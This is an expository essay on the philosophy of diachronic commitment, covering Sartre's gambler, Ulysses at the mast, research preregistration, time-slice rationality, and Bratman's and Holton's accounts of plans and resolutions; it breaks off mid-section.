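# Should past commitments bind a later agent, and what could give them force?

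## Past decisions and later choices

People often decide what they will do long before they do it, by making resolutions, giving promises, signing contracts or adopting rules for themselves. By the time they act, they may know more, feel tempted, or care about different things. Philosophers of action and decision theorists ask whether the earlier decision should still constrain the later choice, and what, if anything, gives it force. A commitment, in the broad sense, is a decision, resolution, promise or adopted policy by which an agent means to settle a later choice. The earlier agent makes the commitment, and the later agent, who is the same agent at the moment of acting, has to choose whether to honour it. These terms leave open how much the agent has changed in between.

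### The gambler and the mast

In *The Encounter with Nothingness*, a passage from *Being and Nothingness*, Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely decided never to gamble again. The next day he walks up to the gaming table and finds that the decision does not restrain him. Sartre rejects the usual explanation, that the sight of the table reawakens a craving which overpowers reason. His gambler does not want to play, and he expects his resolution to stop him, but he finds only the memory of a moment when ruin and his family's disappointment made gambling look forbidden. For the resolution to help, he would have to make it again from scratch, and feel the old fear rather than recall it. Sartre calls this experience anguish and pairs it with vertigo. A walker on a cliff path cannot guarantee now that he will not throw himself off at the next bend, and the gambler finds that he could not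 have guaranteed yesterday that he would not gamble today.

Sartre says that anguish is no proof of freedom; he is describing a way of being aware of oneself. Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, draws a general difficulty from the case. On his reading the gambler is not weak-willed, because every past resolution becomes something the agent remembers, and remembering a decision does not make anyone act on it. Ferrero adds that an agent who can bind herself by an act of will can apparently unbind herself by another. Yet decisions mostly work. He quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that nobody would get wet feet if we could predict the weather as well as we predict people who have told us their intentions. The gambler's case therefore shows that a past decision need not compel, but not that past decisions have no force. It certainly does not show that it is all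 right for him to play, just as being able to break a promise to a friend does not make it all right to do so.

In Homer's *Odyssey* (translated by A. T. Murray, 1919), the goddess Circe warns Ulysses that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths, and tells him how he can hear it and live. He orders his crew in advance to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go, then stops their ears with wax and has them bind him hand and foot to the mast. When he hears the song, he longs to stay and signals with his eyebrows for release, but two of the crew add more rope. They free him once the ship is out of earshot. According to the essay on the passage in the Dickinson College Commentaries, he has had the experience without the penalty.

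The ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast would have held him just as well if his plan had been foolish or if he had never chosen to be tied. He did not need to see his earlier decision as a reason to stay. But that decision did give his crew a reason to keep him there. He had ordered them to ignore any later order to release him, and when he gave one, they obeyed the earlier order.

A commitment has normative force if it bears on what the later agent ought to do, and causal force if it affects what the later agent does. The gambler's resolution has lost its causal force at the table, but it may or may not still have normative force. The ropes have causal force whether or not Ulysses still respects his plan.

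Ferrero separates the possibilities further with the example of a philosopher who decides today to spill ink during tomorrow's lecture, to illustrate a point about intentional action. She could take a pill that will cause convulsions at the right moment, so that her arm knocks over the inkpot. As with the mast, she would then not be choosing anything tomorrow. She could instead hire someone to kill her if she fails to spill the ink. She would then choose, but for a reason unrelated to the merits of spilling ink, and Ferrero counts this as a way of manipulating oneself. Or she could simply decide, and spill the ink tomorrow because she still finds it worth doing. The pill and the hired killer are both commitment devices, arrangements an agent makes now to restrict its later options or attach penalties to some of them. Only the plain decision leaves her acting on the merits of the act itself,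 and no device enforces it.

### A researcher changes her standard

Neither the gambler nor Ulysses has come to think his earlier decision was a mistake. Cases are harder when the later agent disagrees with the earlier one.

Suppose a researcher is about to test a treatment. She publicly registers that she will judge her data by standard A, a statistical test with a strict cut-off. A year later she prefers standard B, which has a looser one. This could have happened in at least three ways.

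- She has learned that A is flawed. The test assumes something about her measurements that turns out to be false.
- B happens to yield a publishable result. By A the treatment does nothing; by B it has an effect that a journal will print.
- She has come to value different things in research. When she registered, she cared most about never announcing an effect that is not there. Now she cares more about not overlooking a treatment that works.

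It is hard in practice to tell whether a researcher has abandoned A because it is flawed or because she prefers B's result, since wanting that result gives her a motive to find flaws in A. Richard Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* defines weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in the face of the very inclinations it was meant to defeat. By this definition, someone who revises because she now believes the resolution rested on a false premise is not weak-willed, even if her new belief is unreasonable, unless the belief is a rationalisation prompted by those inclinations. Applying the definition therefore requires knowing what led to her belief, which she may be poorly placed to judge.

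The change of values is a different kind of case. A reader's reply to *What We Owe the Past*, an essay on an online forum, suggests one way to distinguish it. A twenty-year-old vows to give monthly to a charity, and at thirty learns that the charity does harm. He would never have made the vow if someone had briefly explained the facts to him. The researcher who learns of the flaw in A could convince her earlier self in the same way. If only her values have changed, she has no new facts to present, and her earlier self might hear her out and register A again. A is now a discarded criterion, a standard she once used and no longer endorses.

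Austin, who wrote the essay, made a commitment of this kind at 17, when his Catholic confirmation committed him to weekly mass for life. At 27 his relationship with the church is more complicated, but by his own count he still goes on 95 to 98 per cent of Sundays, partly for what he gets out of it and partly out of a limited obligation to the person he was. Another reader answered that his past selves are "informative, not normative" for what he decides now. They disagree about whether a past self can create obligations, rather than about any fact of Austin's life.

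Researchers do register studies in advance, a practice called preregistration, and its rules are relevant to the example. The Center for Open Science, which promotes the practice, says that a registered plan can be changed. Before analysis begins, the researcher may file a new plan, and the Center recommends that she keep the old one, link to it and explain the change. Once analysis has begun, she may still try B, but she should label it exploratory and also report the results of A. As an exception, if the data do not meet the assumptions of the registered test, she can switch to a suitable one. She must then state the original plan, explain the change and link to the outdated analysis.

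The register is therefore a good example of a weaker kind of binding, which works by friction. A hard barrier removes an option, or forbids it however much the agent would gain from it. Friction leaves the option open but places a burden on departing from the commitment or requires a stronger reason for doing so. Ulysses at the mast faces a hard barrier, while the researcher faces friction because she may use B but must disclose that she has departed from A.

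How much a past plan constrains a researcher depends on whether anyone checks for departures from it. *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) cites a count of 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*, of which 93 per cent departed from their plans at least once. Of the studies that departed, 36 per cent disclosed none of it. Willroth and Atherton also surveyed 34 editors of psychology journals, asking how departures affected their view of a manuscript on a scale from 1 (significantly negative) to 5 (significantly positive). The editors gave an average of 3.3 to a departure that was disclosed and explained, and 1.3 to one that came to light only in review. The sample is small, drawn from 170 people approached, and these editors preregister more than half of their own research, so they may be stricter about concealment than the field at large. Still, they penalise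 concealment and are close to neutral about departures that are reported openly. A researcher who conceals a departure may escape the penalty, since the editors said they check a manuscript against its plan only about 65 per cent of the time.

### Kinds of commitment

The word "commitment" covers several things that behave differently when the later agent has second thoughts.

An intention is the simplest kind of past commitment. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which an agent fills in over time. Someone who merely wants to see a film tonight can keep weighing it against reading a novel. Once she intends to see the film, she treats the question as settled, so she starts looking up times and doesn't reopen the matter unless something relevant changes. Reopening a settled question is called reconsideration, and much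 of the dispute about commitment concerns when reconsideration is appropriate.

A resolution, in Holton's sense, is an intention that serves partly to defeat contrary inclinations the agent expects to have. A reviewer of his later book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* summarises it as an intention to do something together with a second intention not to abandon the first when those inclinations arrive. Someone who drops a resolution because of the desire it was meant to resist is therefore open to the charge of weak will, whereas someone who switches restaurants because of a new desire is merely fickle. Holton does not think that every resolution should be kept. A person who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, is being stubborn if he holds out on the second day against a thirst far worse than he had imagined.

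A policy is an intention about a class of occasions. "I do not gamble" is a policy, while "I will not gamble tonight" is an intention about a single occasion. Sartre's gambler has made his policy a resolution as well. It can be tempting to make an exception to a policy, because one exception rarely does much damage.

When one person makes a promise to another, the recipient can cancel it, which is called release, but the person who made it ordinarily cannot. This makes it awkward, though tempting, to compare a resolution to a promise to oneself. A gambler who makes a promise to himself is also its recipient, so he seems able to release himself whenever he likes.

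A criterion is a standard or value by which an agent ranks its options, not a decision. Standard A is a criterion, and the researcher's registration is a commitment to use it. When her values change, she loses the criterion, but the commitment remains on the public record.

Some philosophers would object to calling all of these commitments. Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, reserves the word for a psychological state sturdier than intention, one that tends to persist even against some new reasons to do otherwise. In his example, a man doodling in a café for no reason will stop for almost anything, such as a friendly neighbour or an errand. If he is doodling to escape the notice of a neighbour he dislikes, he will put off even his wife's request to leave. Alonso thinks the difference is that the man now endorses a reason for doodling, and this endorsement steadies his intention.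 This account is awkward for the researcher whose values have changed, because the endorsement that steadied her commitment to A is gone. If she is still bound to A, the source must be something other than her present state of mind, and much of the dispute is about whether such a source exists.

### What is in dispute

We can ask three separate questions about the researcher. The first is whether she ought to keep to A. The second is what kind of "ought" that would be. It might be rational, so that dropping A without good grounds would be a kind of incoherence. It might be prudential. The philosopher Sarah Paul argues that each decision an agent abandons is evidence that her decisions do not determine what she does, which makes them less useful to her next time. Or it might be moral, because other people read the register and rely on it. One of these may apply without the others. If A is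 flawed, the researcher may owe her readers a frank account of the change and have no reason of any kind to go on using A. The third question is what could cause her to keep to A, or at least to admit to B, and answering it would not tell her whether she should.

The worry about past decisions is usually put as a dilemma. If you simply carry out this morning's decision about lunch, your earlier self seems to be giving the orders. If you decide afresh at noon, there was no point in deciding this morning. In *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, Nefsky and Tenenbaum deny that this is a deep puzzle. They reply that the earlier and later selves are the same agent, so someone who follows through is acting on her own freely formed intention. That seems right about lunch, but it is less help to the researcher, who no longer shares the judgement her intention was based on and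 wants to know whether the intention should count anyway.

There are five main views on whether past decisions should bind later choices. On the time-slice view, what an agent rationally ought to do depends only on its mental states at that moment, so a past decision has no authority of its own. Bratman's planning view holds that agents with limited time and foresight need stable plans, which gives them reason not to reopen settled questions. Defenders of resolute choice say that an agent should carry out the plan that was best when it was adopted, even if another act now looks better; on the related view of updateless choice, the agent should follow the policy that was best before it received its present information. Others hold that a commitment is owed to oneself, much as a promise is owed to someone else, and that an agent who breaks it is accountable to itself. Finally, some think that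 commitments help make an agent who it is, so that one who dropped them at every change of mind would hardly be a single agent over time.

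## The view that only present reasons count

On the time-slice view, the fact that the researcher registered standard A a year ago is not in itself a reason for her to use it now. She should go by what she now knows and values, which includes what she knows about the people who read the register. The fullest defence comes from Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, who divides the view into two claims:

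- Synchronicity: what attitudes an agent ought to have at a time does not directly depend on what attitudes it has at other times.
- Impartiality: when an agent works out what attitudes to have, its beliefs about its own attitudes at other times play the same role as its beliefs about other people's.

A time-slice is a person at a moment. Hedden claims only that time-slices are what we should assess as rational or irrational, not that people are literally made up of them. The word "directly" still lets the past matter through memories and other traces in the agent's present state of mind. *Time-Slice Rationality* is about belief, but Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* extends the view to action, arguing that what it is rational to do should not depend on past beliefs or actions. Sarah Moss, who defends a similar view, allows that a whole person can be rational, but only in the derivative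 sense that the person's actions and opinions at various times are rational.

According to the time-slice view, no requirements are irreducibly diachronic. Ryan Doody's *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines an irreducibly diachronic requirement as one that someone can break without breaking any requirement about how she ought to be at a single time.

### Two arguments for the view

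Hedden's first argument starts from puzzles about personal identity. In his example, a teletransporter in New York scans and vaporises the body of a woman called Pre, and exact duplicates appear in Los Angeles (Lefty) and San Francisco (Righty). Philosophers disagree about whether either of them is Pre. Suppose Lefty now learns something new and wonders what to believe. Hedden thinks her present evidence settles what she should believe, so she does not need to find out first whether she is Pre.

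Under conditionalization, the standard rule for updating beliefs, an agent who learns E should set her new confidence in H equal to her old confidence in H given E, or P1(H) = P0(H | E). P0 and P1 must belong to the same person, so Pre's opinions constrain Lefty only if Lefty is Pre. The argument seems to apply to decisions too. If Pre had resolved never to gamble, and people must keep their own resolutions, Lefty would have to settle the metaphysical dispute about whether she is Pre before she could decide whether to enter a casino.

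One could replace identity in these rules with psychological continuity, which Lefty certainly has with Pre. Hedden replies that continuity comes in degrees, which would be hard to build into a precise rule. He also asks why continuity should affect what to believe, since it is not evidence about the matter in question. This second reply is stronger for belief than for action. Continuity with Pre gives Lefty no evidence about physics, but it could affect what she has reason to do, as friendship does.

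The other argument is that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, and that this perspective consists of one's present mental state. Hedden illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. A fair coin toss determines whether a traveller goes to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, the guardians will replace her memory of the journey with a false memory of mountains as she arrives. She goes by the mountains, and on the way she is rightly certain of it. On arrival, she should be only 50 per cent confident that she came by the mountains, because she would have the same apparent memory either way. If she updated by conditionalization, she would stay certain, since she has learned nothing new about her route.

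Hedden claims only that what an agent ought to believe depends on her present mental state, not that she must be able to tell infallibly what state she is in. Podgorski (2016) replies that even if Synchronicity were true, there could still be norms that apply across time. Reasoning, for instance, takes time, and we can apparently judge whether it is done well. Someone who holds the time-slice view can accept norms for reasoning, provided those norms derive from norms about the attitudes an agent should have at each moment.

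One objection to this view is that rational people might seem to need some consistency over time. Hedden imagines a physicist, Fickle Frank, who changes his preferred interpretation of quantum mechanics several times in one day without any new evidence. Frank seems irrational, whereas physicists at a conference who disagree with one another do not. Hedden's explanation is that the conference physicists have different evidence, while Frank's stays the same all day. It cannot support all his opinions, so he is irrational whenever he holds one it doesn't support. This explanation assumes that a body of evidence supports only one opinion. Reasons for action are often less decisive, so the explanation is harder to extend to people who keep changing their plans.

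### Bootstrapping and sunk costs

An opponent might say that deciding to do something creates a reason to do it. John Broome argues against this in *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001):

1. Suppose you have no reason for or against some act, and you happen to decide on it.
2. If intentions are reasons, you now have a reason to do it.
3. You have no reason against it, so the balance of reasons favours the act.
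4. You therefore ought to do it, although nothing has changed except that you decided to.

Broome finds this conclusion implausible and so rejects the claim that intentions are reasons. He calls the argument the bootstrapping objection, in honour of Bratman, who raised it. In his example even the slightest reason is enough, because no reason opposes it. A decision to do something foolish would have to outweigh the reasons against doing it. But if decisions carried any weight, an agent could make a slightly foolish act reasonable by deciding on it, and if they carried a lot of weight, she could make a very foolish act reasonable too.

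A better rule that still gives the past decision a role is hard to find. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, considers the simple rule that you ought to intend now what you intended earlier. This would make it rational to stick to a plan that you now see no grounds for. If we add that you must still believe there are adequate grounds, then that belief is enough to make your intention rational, and it no longer matters whether you had the intention before. Bratman answers the objection by appealing to the benefits of stable plans.

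A similar argument concerns sunk costs, the money or effort an agent has already spent and cannot recover. Suppose someone has spent £8,000 on restoring a boat. Finishing the work will cost another £3,000, and she could then sell the boat for £2,500. She will have lost £8,500 in all if she finishes and £8,000 if she abandons it. Finishing would therefore leave her £500 worse off, and would do so even if she had spent only £80 so far. Her past spending is the same whatever she does next, so it cannot favour either option. On this view, the same is true of her past decision to restore the boat.

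On the time-slice view, she should still consider what her spending has achieved. If the finished boat would sell for £4,000 and only £3,000 of work remains, she should finish it, even though starting it was a mistake. On this view, her reason is the state of the boat, not the money she put into it. Some philosophers, including Antti Kauppinen, think past investment can itself be a reason to carry on.

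### Why past decisions seem to bind

Holders of the time-slice view can explain much of the influence of past decisions without granting them authority, for example by treating them as evidence. Hedden thinks that if you believe that ten years ago you thought you were eating cereal, you should now believe that you were. You would trust your earlier self for the same sort of reason that you trust a weather forecaster, who is better informed than you are. Likewise, an agent who decided something when she was calm and well informed has reason to take her own advice later.

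Deliberating again also takes time and effort. Ferrero describes a stored intention as a summary of earlier deliberation, which saves the agent from repeating it. He thinks she ought to keep such an intention if she believes that her time and capacity for thought are scarce, and that the intention is correctly remembered and still warranted. Even when she could now make a better choice, the improvement may not justify deliberating again or undoing the steps she has taken. An agent who could weigh everything instantly and with full information, and whose outlook never changed, would not need to remember her intentions.

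Ferrero's constraint fits the time-slice view because it concerns only attitudes the agent has now. If she has forgotten an intention, the constraint does not require her to adopt it again.

Other people rely on our decisions too. In an example from *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality* (Altner 2021), Ann tells her colleague Bob that she intends to go to South Korea in the summer, and he arranges his holiday for the same time so that he won't be alone in the office. If Ann thinks of cancelling, Bob's arrangements are a present fact that gives her a reason not to.

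The view also allows an agent to restrict what it can do later if it has good reasons now, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, worries that people treat mere intentions as if they were binding in this way. Since people could still decide otherwise, they may not get the benefits of a real commitment.

The view gives different advice in the three versions of the researcher's case. If she has learned that A rests on a false assumption, her registration is no longer good evidence that A is the right test, and she should drop A. If she prefers B because it yields a publishable result, she should distrust that preference. She chose A before she knew which test would favour her, so her earlier judgement is probably the better guide, and her readers expect her to follow it. This verdict doesn't require her past choice to have any authority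 of its own, but it does assume that she still wants to know whether the treatment works. If she now cares only about publishing, her main reason not to switch is what she owes her readers.

The view's consequences are hardest to accept when her values have changed. She understands why she once cared most about avoiding false alarms, but she no longer agrees. By analogy with Impartiality, she might give her old opinion only as much weight as she would give the opinion of a thoughtful colleague who still held it. She owes her readers an account of the change, though she would not owe one if she had written the plan in a private notebook.

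### Answering for past acts

If an earlier decision has no authority over a later agent, it may seem unfair to blame the later agent for what the earlier one did. This does not follow from Hedden's view, since he allows that the same person exists at both times. Sebo, in *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, argues that we could hold people responsible even if each of us became a new agent every few seconds. Only the agent who acted would be directly responsible, but we already hold people responsible in other ways for things that someone else did:

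- Complicity: each member of a team of assassins is responsible for taking part in the killing, even if they contributed at different times.
- Indirect responsibility: someone who hands over a gun, when he could foresee that the other person would shoot somebody, deserves some blame for doing so.
- Criticizability: if one of two identical twins drives drunk and kills a child, the family may criticise the other for being disposed to do the same.
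- Liability: a president may have to apologise for a war that she had no part in starting, because she took on responsibility for her country's past acts when she accepted the office.

Sebo compares a person's successive agents to American administrations, which each have only four to eight years in office and can achieve little unless they build on their predecessors' work and plan for their successors. If the researcher conceals her change of test, the agent who later enjoys the credit for the paper is carrying on the same project, has probably kept the same dispositions, and is benefiting from the deception. Each of these is a reason to hold her accountable. Sebo's argument gives less support to private resolutions, because a new administration may have to apologise for its predecessor's policy but need not continue it.

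Andrew Khoury's *Synchronic and diachronic responsibility* (2012) distinguishes an agent's responsibility for an act when she performs it from her responsibility for it later. Khoury grounds later responsibility in psychological connectedness rather than personal identity. Since connectedness comes in degrees, an agent who has changed a great deal since acting may be less responsible than one who has hardly changed. Hedden's objection to using continuity in rules for belief does not apply here, because whether someone deserves blame is not a question about her evidence.

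### The agent who keeps switching

Altner uses Sartre's example of a student in occupied France, whom he calls Paula, to test the idea that rationality concerns only the present. She must choose between joining the Free French and looking after her ageing mother. The options are incommensurable, meaning that the reasons for each have no common unit of measurement, so neither set outweighs the other. In the morning she decides to join the resistance. By evening she regrets leaving her mother, reconsiders and decides to stay. The next morning she feels she is failing her political ideals and switches again. She goes on like this until it is too late to do either.

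Paula's reasons permit each choice she makes, yet something seems to have gone wrong. If her options were exactly equal, any progress towards one of them would break the tie. Altner accepts that this can happen, for example if Paula buys a gun to fight with. But the more important the choice, the less likely a small step is to settle it.

Hedden has a general reply to cases in which a series of reasonable choices ends badly. He develops it in response to an argument about betting, put here in everyday terms. A woman thinks there is an even chance of rain tonight and that, if it rains, there is a 75 per cent chance that tomorrow's match will be cancelled. Yet once she sees rain, she will put that chance at only 65 per cent. A bookmaker offers her bets 1 and 2 today, and will offer bet 3 if it rains. Each bet looks exactly fair to her when he offers it, so he adds a cent to make it worth taking.

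| Outcome | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | $0 | −$5 | not offered | −$5 |
| Rain, match cancelled | $25 | $5 | −$35 | −$5 |
| Rain, match played | −$75 | $5 | $65 | −$5 |

Whatever happens, she loses $5, less a cent or two. Defenders of conditionalization conclude that departing from it was irrational. Hedden replies that they are assuming what they need to prove. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. We do not usually call either of them irrational. Hedden thinks the woman today and the woman tomorrow are in the same position, since each prefers to take her own bets and wishes the other would refuse hers. Lenman, reviewing Hedden's book in *Reasons without Humans*, reports the corresponding claim about action: the rational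 "ought" does not apply to sequences of acts, and having stable intentions is like having a good memory. On this account, Paula lacks something useful but is not irrational.

The comparison with prisoners fits the woman who bets better than it fits Paula. The prisoners' interests conflict, whereas Paula wants both morning and evening to do right by her country or her mother rather than fail them both. She also remembers what she decided and can see that she is starting to switch back and forth. That suggests another reply, that she has a reason now to stop reconsidering. But this reply works only if staying with her choice tonight makes her more likely to stay with it tomorrow. If she expects to switch again anyway, she gains nothing by holding firm once.

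Sergio Tenenbaum takes the opposite view to Hedden's. According to Andreou, Tenenbaum holds that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. If he is right, we can criticise what Paula does over the week even if she didn't choose badly on any single day.

### Broome's minimal requirement

Broome denies that intentions are reasons, but he thinks they are subject to one rational requirement over time, which he describes as a requirement not to forget an intention. If you intend to do something, you must later either still intend it or be considering whether to do it, unless a "cancelling event" has occurred in between. Cancelling events include coming to believe that you have done it or that it is impossible, and considering whether to do it. Fernando Rudy-Hiller's *In defense of a strong persistence requirement on intention* (2020) places Broome between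 Bratman, who thinks it irrational to abandon an intention except for a better-supported alternative, and Tenenbaum, who denies any requirement to persist.

del Corral (2015), in *Diachronic Requirements on Practical Commitments*, argues that forgetting is not irrational. Someone who slips on the way to work, hits her head and forgets that she meant to watch the last episode of a series has had an accident. Rationality might require her to set a reminder, but not to remember. del Corral also thinks that Broome makes it too easy to drop an intention, because merely considering the question is enough. If you planned to tidy your desk, start to wonder whether you have time, and are interrupted before you decide, your intention seems to be suspended and not gone. She would require you either to try to do what you intended or to decide against it.

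Paula meets both requirements, since she never forgets her intention and makes a new decision each time. Altner objects that Broome's requirement places no limit on when she may reconsider. Broome could reply that she should notice what she loses by switching and resolve not to reconsider. But if her mother's health then got much worse, she ought to think again, and she cannot list in advance everything that should make her reconsider. If she instead judges each piece of news as it arrives, Altner thinks the question is never really settled.

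Altner proposes that an agent should reconsider only in response to information that would have changed her assessment when she first deliberated. Paula knew from the start that she would be leaving her mother, so her regret in the evening is no reason to reconsider, whereas a sharp decline in her mother's health would be. Under this rule, her earlier deliberation directly affects what she should do now, which the time-slice view does not allow. Ferrero's constraint is more permissive. It lets an agent give up an intention for another that she thinks equally well supported, because he considers a ban on such switches too conservative.

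## The view that agents need stable plans

Altner's rule would stop Paula from reopening her decision every evening, but it doesn't explain why a settled question should stay settled. According to Bratman's planning theory, it should because human agents have limited time and foresight and many projects that must fit together, so they need to decide some things early and build on those decisions. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) describes what such early decisions do and why an agent might care about keeping them.

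### How a plan works

Suppose a woman decides in spring to start a law degree in the autumn. Like the woman who intended to see a film, she treats the question as settled unless something relevant changes. But her plan is partial, and she still has to work out how to pay the fees, because she can't get the degree otherwise. The plan also limits which options she considers. A well-paid job abroad would cover the fees, but she leaves it out of her deliberation because she could not take it and attend the course.

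Plans also have levels. In Bratman's example, a student who switches from criminal law to tort law changes a sub-plan while keeping the overall plan of earning a law degree. If she has learned something that gives her conclusive reason to switch, persisting with criminal law would be stubborn. An agent can therefore revise a commitment at one level while still carrying out the plan above it. Computer scientists have since built software agents based on this model of planning.

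### Why a plan is not one more reason

Ferrero turns the bootstrapping objection into a dilemma by arguing that a reason created by a decision is one reason too many. If the woman still sees the case for studying law, she doesn't need a further reason to do it. If she no longer sees it, the further reason pushes her towards something she thinks is not worth doing.

Bratman's early work avoids the dilemma by giving the decision a different role. As Ferrero reads it, an agent carries out past decisions because she has habits and dispositions that keep her from reconsidering them. When autumn comes, the woman doesn't reconsider whether to study law, so she doesn't weigh her earlier decision alongside the merits of law. If the university cancels the course and she does reconsider, she should go by the merits as they now stand. Her plan had force only by keeping her from reconsidering, so it cannot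 make a bad option better once she does.

On this view, we should judge an agent's habits of reconsidering plans rather than each use of them. Someone with good habits will occasionally carry out a plan that she would have dropped if she had thought again, but the habits may still be worth having.

The disposition must also leave the agent able to stop as soon as she judges that the act is not worth doing. Ferrero points out that if a decision made her unable even to consider alternatives, it would be working like brainwashing. Bratman agrees that an agent carrying out a plan still controls what she does, unlike a player following through on a tennis swing.

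Plans can also create ordinary reasons. Someone who plans a trip may buy a non-refundable ticket, which makes staying home more expensive. Bratman calls this the snowball effect. Holders of the time-slice view can accept it, since the ticket is a present fact. But the effect doesn't explain why a plan should have any force before the agent has acted on it.

### From useful habits to self-governance

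The usefulness of planning habits leaves a gap. It does not show that an agent goes wrong if she abandons a plan on one occasion when doing so costs her nothing. Bratman later looked for a requirement that would apply to each case in its own right. As Ferrero reports it, the proposal is that an agent is irrational if she does all of the following:

- she intends at one time to do something later;
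- she remains confident throughout that her grounds adequately support this intention;
- she nevertheless abandons it when the time comes.

An agent can meet the requirement either by following through or by changing her assessment of the grounds, so it does not require her to carry out a plan she now thinks is bad.

Bratman defends this kind of stability by appealing to self-governance. An agent governs herself at a given time if her practical standpoint (what she cares about, her plans and her policies) is coherent and guides what she does. Ulysses successfully manages himself by having himself tied to the mast, but he does not govern himself while the Sirens are singing. To govern herself over time, an agent must govern herself at each relevant moment, and those moments must be connected in the right way.

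The connections resemble those between people who act together. Partners in a shared project each intend to carry it out partly through the other's intentions, and they fit their detailed plans to one another. Similarly, someone who decides in the morning how to handle certain questions at an evening interview counts on the intention she will have by then, and in the evening she fills in the details to fit that decision. Bratman admits that the comparison is only partial, since what she does in the evening cannot affect the morning. A closer parallel is a cathedral built by several generations. He also rejects the idea of a bargain between earlier and later selves, because the earlier self will not be around to respond if the later one breaks it.

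Temptation makes this account harder to apply. Suppose you resolve in the morning to have only one glass of wine at tonight's party, knowing that once you are there you will think it better to drink more. Keeping the resolution means acting against your evaluation at the time, which is normally a failure of self-governance, but breaking it means losing the connection with your earlier plan. Bratman answers that agents who govern themselves over time also care about doing so as an end in itself. If you care about it enough, your overall standpoint at the party favours stopping at one glass, and your evaluation can shift back to match. He thinks self-governance over time is more worth wanting than mere steadfastness, which he compares to a concern for mental tidiness. He accepts that other ends may outweigh self-governance over time.

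Bratman adds a no-regret condition, because this end might otherwise seem to favour carrying out any plan. It might even favour drinking the toxin in the toxin puzzle, where someone gets a reward for deciding to drink a disgusting toxin, whether or not she later drinks it. Under the condition, sticking with a plan contributes to self-governance only if the agent would not regret it at the plan's end, judging her choice by what she believed about the facts when she made it. You would regret having drunk the toxin, but the morning after the party you would not regret having stopped at one glass. He thinks this later attitude matters because the plan extends beyond the moment of choice, so the agent has to act "together" with her later self as well as her earlier one.

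The condition separates the two cases without assuming that people care more about avoiding toxin than about drinking wine. But it settles the party case only because your evaluation changes back by morning. Someone whose values had changed permanently might regret having kept her resolution.

### When the reasons do not decide

Bratman's requirement also applies when the reasons support two options equally well, or when the options cannot be compared. Paula has adequate grounds both for joining the resistance and for staying with her mother. If she decides on one and then switches, while still thinking her grounds for the first were adequate, she violates the requirement. Bratman calls this shuffling and says it makes her less self-governing over time, even if she governs herself at each moment.

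Ferrero objects that Bratman's requirement is an untenable "practical conservatism", which favors an existing plan without justification. The first steps of a plan often break the tie between it and the alternatives, and then the agent has an ordinary reason to continue. The requirement makes a difference only when switching is still as well supported as continuing after those steps. Insisting on continuing because of the effort already spent would then be the sunk-cost fallacy. Ferrero accepts that people who often switch plans waste time and effort. He thinks this supports a general policy of sticking with plans, with some exceptions, but does not make each switch irrational.

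Nefsky and Tenenbaum give the example of a customer choosing between two shirts that she likes equally. She asks for the red one, then the blue, then the red, then the blue. She is indecisive, but she thinks throughout that either shirt would do. They think going to lunch between changes of mind makes no difference.

Bratman can reply that Paula fails to act together with herself when she shuffles, even if her values stay constant. But he concedes that when two options are incomparable, adding a consideration in favour of one need not make it better than the other. Paula's concern for self-governance may therefore count in favour of keeping to her first choice without making that choice the better one. Ferrero seems to be right about a single harmless switch. Paula's repeated switching is worse because she ends up doing neither thing, and his general policy would cover that.

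### Resolutions and shifting judgement

Bratman's drinker knows in advance that her judgement will change at the party, and Holton builds his account of resolutions around such changes. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) explains that Holton's definition of weakness of will departs from the traditional view, which equates it with akrasia, or acting against what one judges best. Someone who gives in to temptation has often changed her mind first. A smoker who has resolved to quit tells herself that one last cigarette will do no harm, and when she lights it she is doing what she now thinks best. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton argues that addicts are often different, because they continue to judge that they should stop.

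If temptation affects judgement, the smoker can't protect her plan by promising herself to do whatever seems best at the time. A resolution helps by stopping her from reconsidering. *We don't torture* (Holton 2017) applies the idea to morality, where resolutions can defeat the rationalisations that temptation produces. Presidents Bush and Obama both said "We don't torture", but Holton takes Bush to have been stating a fact and Obama a resolution. An interrogator who lets himself ask whether this prisoner is an exception may easily find reasons to think so.

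It is less clear that keeping the question closed is rational, because the agent may know that she would change her mind if she thought about it again. On Holton's account, as *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) presents it, a resolution gives her a reason to avoid reconsidering, not a reason against smoking. Nefsky and Tenenbaum point out that Holton does not think she should act against her current judgement. If she does reconsider and concludes that she should smoke, it would no longer be rational for her to act on the resolution.

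Whether an agent has good reason not to reconsider depends on why she expects to change her mind. In one of Nefsky and Tenenbaum's examples, a woman has promised her aunt a quilt and must spend the evening sewing, but she knows that her cousin will invite her to a karaoke bar. She keeps chanting "quilt for auntie!" so that she won't deliberate. In another, someone jumps into a cold pool to recover a wedding ring and chants "must get the ring" to avoid thinking about the discomfort. The swimmer made no earlier decision, but like the quilter she has reason not to deliberate because she would probably do it badly. The smoker has the same reason if she predicted, when calm, that craving would lead her to make excuses. A dogmatist who won't read his critics because they would change his mind has no such reason unless he has grounds to think that they would mislead him.

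A resolution may still be unable to withstand temptation. In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Liberman objects that the second intention in Holton's analysis, the intention not to abandon the first, is just as vulnerable to temptation. A smoker may decide that tonight is a good night to be less strict with herself. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) adds that extra reasons for the second intention will not be enough, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so salient.

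Bratman thinks that people often do reconsider and still resist, so there must be more to willpower than keeping the question closed. Others try to explain how someone could rationally keep a resolution after her judgement has shifted:

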